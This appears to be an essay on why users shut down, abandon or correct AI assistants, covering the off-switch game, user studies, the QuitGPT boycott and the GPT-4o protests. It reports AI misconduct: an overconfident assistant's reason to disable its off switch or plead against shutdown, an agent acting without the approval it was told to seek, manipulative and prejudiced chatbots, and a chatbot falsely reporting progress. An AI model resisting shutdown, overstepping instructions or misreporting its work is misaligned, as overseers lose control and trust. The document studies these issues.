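Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes in a more forgiving way. Their fallible human errs less often when more is at stake, and lets the robot act with probability

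1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, Marta would wrongly stop a good assistant about 27% of the time and let a harmful one continue about 2% of the time, which makes the switch worth about 6.5. Partisan mistakes may not follow this pattern. Someone who is angry about hunting might switch off an excellent assistant as readily as a mediocre one.

Another difference is that the human in the model knows what the action is worth to her when she decides, whereas Marta has to guess. *U* also depends on the human's own preferences, so if Marta would really rather do her accounts by hand than use an assistant that opposes hunting, keeping it has a negative value for her, and switching it off is not a mistake.

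Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly studied when a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone. They show that a robot certain of what the human wants has reason to let the human decide only if the human never errs. An assistant that was sure it knew what was good for Marta, and considered her prejudiced, would therefore have a reason to disable the switch, even if its certainty were misplaced. Since Marta can't tell whether that certainty is justified, she has good reason to insist on a working switch, even if she sometimes misuses it.

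*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. An assistant that begged Marta to leave it on would fail the second requirement. Meeting all three may require trade-offs. In the off-switch game, a designer can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain of what people want, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual case for treating resistance to shutdown as an existential risk needs further assumptions and evidence, and that understanding the resistance better would help people judge whether this loss of usefulness, or "safety tax", is worth accepting.

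### When a helpful agent acts without asking

Users can lose trust in a helpful agent because it ignores their instructions, even if they don't object to its values. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) had 30 students and professionals read scenarios and answer as if they were the user. In one, someone taking a language class tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on Day 2. On Day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user what it did. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

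When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's preferred level of intervention in 88.3% of comparisons. In other comparisons, the agent that respected this preference did less complete work. Participants still chose it in 68.3% of cases when the user had required approval, but in only 15.0% when the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. People thus seem to object much more to an agent that acts without required approval than to one that asks needlessly.

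On a 5-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's preference, but rose by only 1.27 when it started doing so again. In one sequence, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants considered the agent's final action appropriate. One participant saw no "major harm" in what an agent had done but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

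Participants judged a fictional user's agent and didn't have to give up a real one. The scenarios also specified the user's preference, though participants sided with the respectful agent about as often when their own preference was different. The study didn't give participants the option of shutting the agent down, so it can't show whether people would switch off an agent that oversteps.

Losing trust in this way can be rational. A harmful agent is presumably more likely than a benevolent one to ignore an explicit instruction, so overstepping is better evidence of bad aims than an unwelcome opinion. Marta can say no if her assistant recommends the charities and waits for her answer, but she has a much stronger reason to switch it off if it sends them her money without asking, even if it meant well.

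### Agreeing in advance to accept an unwelcome answer

Some people might agree beforehand to accept the moral conclusions an AI reaches by reasoning. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) studied a related question by surveying about 1,000 Americans on seven ways of settling social policy, such as democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, or thinking about an issue for a very long time. Respondents mostly agreed that these methods produce good policy.

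Support fell when participants imagined that a wise and well-meaning future society had used the methods and reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, though average opinion was still favourable for six of the seven methods. But most participants expected the methods to produce results closer to their own views, so some may have been endorsing the outcome they hoped for.

In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe (2022) found that people agreed less when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from theirs. Agreement was also much lower when Hobbhahn and Landgrebe replaced the wise future humans with equally intelligent, educated and well-intentioned "benevolent AIs". The figures for humans and AIs came from separate surveys, so differences between the samples may have contributed to this gap. Still, calling an AI benevolent clearly did not make people as comfortable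 with it as with benevolent humans.

The third survey in the series, also called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, asked 1,000 Americans what instructions a very capable AI should follow as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Letting the user's values decide did well for assistants and robots but poorly for government advisers. Telling the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose the one it believes is best for society did well in all three roles.

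This seems to conflict with the follow-up survey, since that instruction leaves a lot to the AI's judgment. The results may differ because the follow-up was about a society in which AIs made all the decisions, while the later survey was about AIs that help people or work for them. Also, few people would object to "the best societal outcome" in the abstract, and respondents weren't asked to imagine an outcome they would hate. Marta might choose an assistant that reflects on what is best for society, then want to get rid of it when it concludes that hunting is wrong.

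### Autonomy and caution against lost benefit and partisan error

The simplest argument for letting Marta shut the assistant down is that the assistant works for her. She can dismiss a human accountant without proving he is dishonest, and an AI should hardly have a stronger claim to its job. Trusting it with her bills also doesn't oblige her to accept its moral guidance. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people make a similar distinction. Participants asked about AI that checks whether people follow moral rules gave it an average preference rating of 46.89, while those asked about AI that makes moral decisions gave it 34.47.

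Caution is another argument for shutdown. Marta's possible loss is four times her possible gain, so she should switch off the assistant if she is less than 80% sure it is good, even if it probably is. If the worst case were −90 instead of −40, she would need to be more than 90% sure to keep it on. Many people want this kind of protection from advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reports that US voters across party lines want developers to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. But people can want that ability without wanting to use it on an assistant that gives unwelcome advice.

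But shutting down a benevolent agent deprives both Marta and her husband of something useful. Her autonomy gives her a good reason to stop using it herself, but a weaker reason to take it away from him. She has a stronger reason to do so if she suspects harm, because an assistant that is stealing from the household threatens both of them.

Partisan error is harder for Marta to detect in herself. Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's judgments of AI depend on whether it matches their own beliefs as well as on their general attitude to AI. How slanted an AI seems also depends partly on who is judging it. Marta could therefore sincerely believe that harmful assistants oppose hunting three times as often as good ones, when the real rates are equal. She would then discard an assistant worth +5 even though her arithmetic was correct. She can check for this by imagining that the assistant had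 praised hunting and recommended a hunting charity on equally thin grounds. If that would not have worried her, she is probably objecting to its opinion.

If many users made this error, shutdowns meant to protect them could make agents less trustworthy. Developers would learn to build assistants that avoid disagreeing with users. The assistants that stayed in use would tell people what they wanted to hear, and they would include any harmful ones that had learned to do so.

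Marta also has options between full access and permanent shutdown. Suppose she stops the assistant from moving money but keeps it for reminders and bookkeeping. That might be worth +6 if it is benevolent and −4 if it is harmful. At 75% confidence that it is benevolent, the restricted assistant is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = +3.5, which is better than switching it off or leaving it in full control. She could also suspend it while an accountant goes through the year's transactions. If the audit could show for certain whether the assistant is benevolent, she would keep it only if it is, which is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on average before subtracting the accountant's fee. A permanent shutdown makes more sense when she can't limit what the assistant does, or when waiting for the audit would give it time to do serious damage.

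## Following users who leave, stay or try to correct an agent

People who are unhappy with a commercial chatbot can cancel their subscription, delete the app, use the agent less or try to change how it behaves. Researchers have to combine records of these actions with surveys to find out how often people abandon agents outside the laboratory.

### What counts as leaving

Suppose Marta gets fed up with her assistant. She cancels her paid plan but keeps using the free version. She deletes the app from her phone and uses the website on her laptop instead. She downloads a rival, tries it twice and forgets about it. When a polling company asks which assistant she likes best, she names the rival. Her cancellation, the deleted app, the rival's download and the poll would all suggest that she had left, and only a record of her use would show that she hadn't.

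Usage records can also be misleading. The number of active users stays the same if as many people arrive as leave, and a weekly total counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who worked with the agent all week.

The number of users a survey finds depends on how it asks about use. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 6% said they ever used Claude, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the market research company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. The two figures cover different populations, but they also differ because people who have only tried Claude can still tell Pew that they use it.

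One agent can also gain users without another losing them. Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics company Apptopia showing that one in five AI users uses several apps.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the campaign's website saying they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions.

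Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* takes its figure from the QuitGPT campaign's website. The article describes the 700,000 as people who had pledged to cancel, and adds that nobody had independently verified the count. A footnote on QuitGPT's page defined taking action as "Shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org", so the count could include someone who reposted the campaign's message and kept paying for ChatGPT.

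On 28 February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had just declined to work with the department on similar terms. The 700,000 claim predates OpenAI's deal, so it can't measure the reaction to the deal. By 2 March the campaign claimed 1.5 million people, and Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reports that this total included people who had shared boycott messages.

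The campaign soon claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this figure included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the number to a banner on the campaign's website, which described it as an estimate based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data".

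Other outlets reported this estimate as the number of users who had left. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* first says that 2.5 million people had pledged to boycott ChatGPT, then that they had "already left". BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) writes of 2.5 million people getting rid of it. MediaPost reports that 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid plans. A few days earlier, the campaign had given the same number for everyone who had taken any action, so someone may have confused the two.

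The campaign later raised its claim to four million, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The table compares each claim with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users around the time of the deal.

| Claim | What it counted | Share of 900 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | Signed pledges to cancel, or reports of having cancelled | 0.002% |
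| 700,000 | People who had joined the campaign or shared it | 0.08% |
| 1.5 million | The same kinds of action, after the Pentagon deal | 0.17% |
| 2.5 million | Estimate from signatures, shares and app data | 0.28% |
| 4 million | Estimate from the same kinds of data, later in 2026 | 0.44% |

Even if all 2.5 million had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost only about one in 360 of its weekly users. The lost revenue could have mattered more, because many users pay nothing. If 700,000 subscribers had really stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month.

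### What people did with their apps

Some people certainly left. Lee reports that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, an increase of 295%. But the percentage doesn't show how many people deleted the app. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes it each day, a 295% increase would make that about four in 10,000.

The number of people using the app in the United States changed much less. It fell 13% on the Saturday of the announcement and another 5% on Sunday, a total of

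1 − 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

But Lee reports that it was only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the 17% was probably the usual weekend drop. The comparison is rough because the date Lee gives for the previous week is a Monday. Worldwide, daily use of ChatGPT rose 3% on 2 March.

Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads that day, for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app had also risen by 28% and 25% on the two days around the announcement. Paying for a subscription is better evidence than a download that people were serious about Claude, but they could have kept ChatGPT as well.

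Deletions stayed high for months. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) gives an increase of 413% for March and 132% for April, each compared with the same month a year earlier. But ChatGPT also had far more users to lose. According to techyes (2026), which also cites Sensor Tower, its monthly users had grown by 78% over the year to April. Deletions per user had therefore risen by a factor of

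2.32 / 1.78 ≈ 1.30

or about 30%, which is much less dramatic than 132%. User growth had slowed from 168% in January, though, and the boycott may be one of several reasons.

### Which tool people prefer

YouGov (2026) asked US adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider using, and then which of those they liked or preferred most. From February to July 2026, 33.7% named ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini, 8.2% Microsoft's Copilot and 6.1% Claude.

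| Tool | Change in preference, February to July |
|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.8 points |
| Copilot | +3.0 points |
| Claude | +0.8 points |
| ChatGPT | −5.9 points |

ChatGPT's drop of 5.9 points is large enough to matter to OpenAI. Nearly all the February answers predate the Pentagon deal, which came on the last day of that month. But anger about the deal probably didn't cause most of the drop, because Claude should then have gained the most. Most of the gain went to Gemini, whose developer, Google, also has an agreement with the Pentagon, according to BGR. YouGov notes that Google had been promoting Gemini heavily during these months.

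YouGov (2026) found similar results in Britain, where preference for ChatGPT fell from 35.8% to 30.7% between March and July, and preference for Claude fell by 4.4 percentage points.

Someone whose first choice changes from ChatGPT to Gemini might still use both every day, so a change in preference also doesn't show that they abandoned ChatGPT. YouGov could miss people who gave up AI altogether, because they would no longer qualify for the survey. A better survey would follow the same people over time and ask what they had stopped using and why.

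### Leaving a company or leaving an agent

The boycott was mainly a protest against OpenAI. Its organisers objected to Brockman's donations, to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model in hiring, and later to the Pentagon deal. They wanted to make an example of the company so that other executives would hesitate to work with Trump.

None of this depended on users disagreeing with anything ChatGPT said. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. The left-wing organisers of QuitGPT were therefore asking people to give up an agent whose answers probably suited them better than they suited Trump's supporters. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the organisers no longer believed in the company's integrity, whatever they thought of the agent's ability or views.

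Tom's Guide describes other users, especially software developers, who were tired of long-winded answers and of "asking for code and getting an ethics lecture". A lecture could annoy people because of its tone, its moral view or the time it wastes. These users might have cancelled in the same week as people who objected to the donations, and a count of cancellations would not separate them by reason.

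Researchers could separate these motives by asking people who left whether they would return if another company bought the model, and whether they would return if OpenAI kept it but changed its answers. Marta would say yes to the first question if she had left because the developer funded a campaign against hunting, and yes to the second if she had left because of the assistant's advice. Researchers could also have people use the same agent under different company names. If use fell under only one name, the agent's views could not be the reason.

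### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also object when a company takes an agent away. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warm manner. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within 24 hours, after they asked for it back. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like GPT-4o's, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

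OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the protests partly to the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI said that it had used feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth to improve later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. If it refers to all 900 million weekly users, 0.1% is 900,000 people, more than the 700,000 QuitGPT claimed early on. The company had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most of those users may not have been able to choose it.

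People missed more than the model's manner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment, such as describing the model as a companion, in 402 (27%). In 93 posts, people expressed both attachment to the model and practical dependence on it. Some had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

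A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o accounted for 8,548 posts (14.9%), while OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company accounted for 8,787. So even people defending a particular agent wrote about its owner roughly as often as about their experiences with it.

There is some dispute over whether these users were reasonable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models and rejected the complaint that the newer ones had become less empathetic. It interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a judgment that the new models were less capable. But even if the new models were just as empathetic, someone who had built a business around the old one's habits would have a practical reason to complain. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese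 and English comments from the week of the change. Some people mourned a friend, while others said the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

The protest doesn't show that people want an agent to agree with them as much as possible. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update after a week because many users found it so flattering that they could no longer use the model. GPT-4o was also both warm and inclined to agree, so the posts can't show which trait people would have protested to keep. They also don't show how many protesters left ChatGPT after the protest failed.

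### Correcting a companion

Some users try to change an agent's values instead of leaving. The best evidence comes from users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner on services such as Replika and Character.AI. For *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2025), Fan, Pei and colleagues collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about companions' prejudiced remarks. They then interviewed 20 people from six countries who had posted such complaints and tried to correct the companion. All had used companions for at least five hours a week for more than six months.

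Misogyny came up in 48 of the posts and prejudice against LGBTQ+ people in 30. One companion told a woman that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman". Another kept treating short users as timid and childlike. These remarks are cruder than a polite recommendation to support a charity, and many attack the user personally, so the companion is unpleasant as well as at odds with the user's values.

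Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies for correcting a companion and grouped them as technical, argumentative or character-based. Some users reasoned with the companion or gently tried to persuade it, while others got angry. Interviewees differed in whether they saw the companion as a machine, a baby or a "cosplayer", an actor whose prejudice belonged to the role it was playing. These views could affect whether a user stays, since someone who blames the role can forgive the AI behind it.

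Attachment was a strong reason to keep trying. One woman said she knew deleting the conversation would solve the problem, but she couldn't let go of the "beautiful memories". Another, who said she had few friends in real life, compared her companion's remark to betrayal by a friend. Both were also hurt more because they were attached.

In *Minion*, Fan, Su and colleagues (2024) helped users with these arguments. They first classified the conflicts in 146 complaints by Schwartz's ten values. Universalism, which includes tolerance and equality, accounted for 37, conformity for 25 and power for 23. Only three involved benevolence. In one of these, a companion claimed to be acting for the user's own good, and the user replied that the companion didn't understand what that meant.

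The team then built Minion, a browser extension that suggests replies when a user is in conflict with a companion. It offers four at a time, drawn from eight strategies:

- *Proposal*: suggest a concrete compromise.
- *Interests*: look for a solution that meets both sides' concerns.
- *Gentle persuasion*: stay calm and explain how the remark feels.
- *Rights*: appeal to a rule or an earlier agreement.
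- *Power*: threaten consequences, such as divorce.
- *Anger expression*: show offence and demand respect.
- *Reason and preach*: explain why the remark is wrong.
- *Out of character*: step outside the role-play and ask the AI to stop.

In one example, an AI companion playing a boyfriend criticises a woman's short skirt. She chooses a suggested reply that offers to dress a little more conservatively, and several turns later he tells her to wear what she wants. The conversation ends well, but she had offered to give up part of what she was defending.

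Twenty-two experienced users tried Minion for a week on 40 conflicts that the researchers had reconstructed from the complaints. Participants combined several strategies, and their attachment to the companion motivated them to repair the relationship. They could not resolve some conflicts because of the companion's character or the platform's rules. For example, a companion whose profile describes a domineering husband may go back to being domineering however well the user argues.

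Neither study can show how often users leave after a conflict. Fan and colleagues recruited the 20 interviewees because they had tried to correct their companions, so people who had deleted the app at the first insult were unlikely to take part. The Minion participants were paid $2 per task and told to resolve each conflict, sometimes with a specific goal such as getting an apology. They also argued with companions the researchers had created, which would have been easier to give up than companions they had known for a year. To measure how often users leave, researchers would need to start with a random sample of users, record conflicts as they happen and check who still uses the app a few months later.

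When something goes wrong, users who can program an agent, or get help doing so, can also change its settings or restrict what it can do. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who could do this because they had built or modified their own companions. Six of them had no previous programming experience. Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of twelve similar systems and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether the code enforces it or the model only has an instruction to follow it. Marta's assistant might still donate without asking after she tells it never to, but it can't once she removes its access to the donation account.

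### Manipulation and mistakes

Some people accept manipulation from an agent even when they notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative response and one neutral one. The manipulative responses included biased framing, exaggerated agreement and attempts to obtain private information. Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants often missed subtler tactics such as flattery, which resemble normal chatbot behaviour.

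One participant said they would stop using the chatbot in response to a scenario involving political steering. This is only one person's answer, but it suggests that some people who dislike such influence, as some PRISM respondents did, would leave because of it.

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews, and visits to participants' homes and offices. Participants who felt that AI had made them more capable generally didn't change how they used it after an error, even a serious one.

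Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because it had helped her in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult. When Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice, a chatbot gave him an invented figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

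Sal used a chatbot every day without trusting it. If people keep an agent for what it lets them do, losing trust in it after a mistake might only make them check its answers more often, or might not change their behavior at all.

Beacock and colleagues studied only daily users, so their sample excludes anyone who had already given up because of errors. Most of the researchers work or have worked for Google, which sells a chatbot, or for a research firm involved in the project. The errors were also failures of ability, not disagreements with the user. Rhonda might have been less forgiving if the chatbot had finished the presentation and added a slide opposing her politics.

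### What keeps people

The most obvious reason to stay with an agent is that it is useful, which can depend on more than the quality of its answers. In a survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better output. A user with these priorities could stay even if they found a rival smarter or more pleasant.

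Leaving also takes effort. Suppose a new assistant would be worth *g* dollars a month more to Marta than her present one, including the relief of no longer hearing about hunting. Moving her records costs her *c* dollars' worth of time, and she expects to use the new assistant for *n* months. She gains by switching if

n × g > c

If *g* is $5 and moving would take an evening she values at $90, the move pays off only if she uses the new assistant for more than 18 months. If the new assistant could import her records and reduce the cost to $15, that would fall to three months. She may stay in the first case and leave in the second, even though she dislikes the old assistant's views equally in both. Claude's downloads rose in 2026 shortly after Anthropic released a feature for importing memory from other chatbots, and Lee suggests the feature may have helped people switch.

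Users can value stored history for sentimental as well as practical reasons. In the complaint posts from the Minion study, users objected when platforms deleted conversations or forced them to start again, because this erased a shared past. But keeping the records doesn't always preserve the relationship. Many people who missed GPT-4o felt that they had lost someone, even though they could talk to GPT-5 in the same app.

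Attachment and a lack of alternatives can reinforce each other. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives used AI for more sensitive matters and felt they gained the most from it. One American, Angela, worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She used a chatbot as her adviser, nutritionist and personal trainer. She could quickly download another chatbot, but would find it much harder to replace it with people. Someone in her position might tolerate a lot of disagreement, and a developer could easily mistake that tolerance for approval.

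An experiment could measure how many people stay with an agent whose views they dislike because moving takes too much effort. Researchers could give some users an agent that shares their values and others one that disagrees with them, then offer a random half of each group a free transfer of all their records to a rival. If the disagreeing agent lost many more users than the agreeing one only among those offered the transfer, the effort of moving had been keeping people with it.
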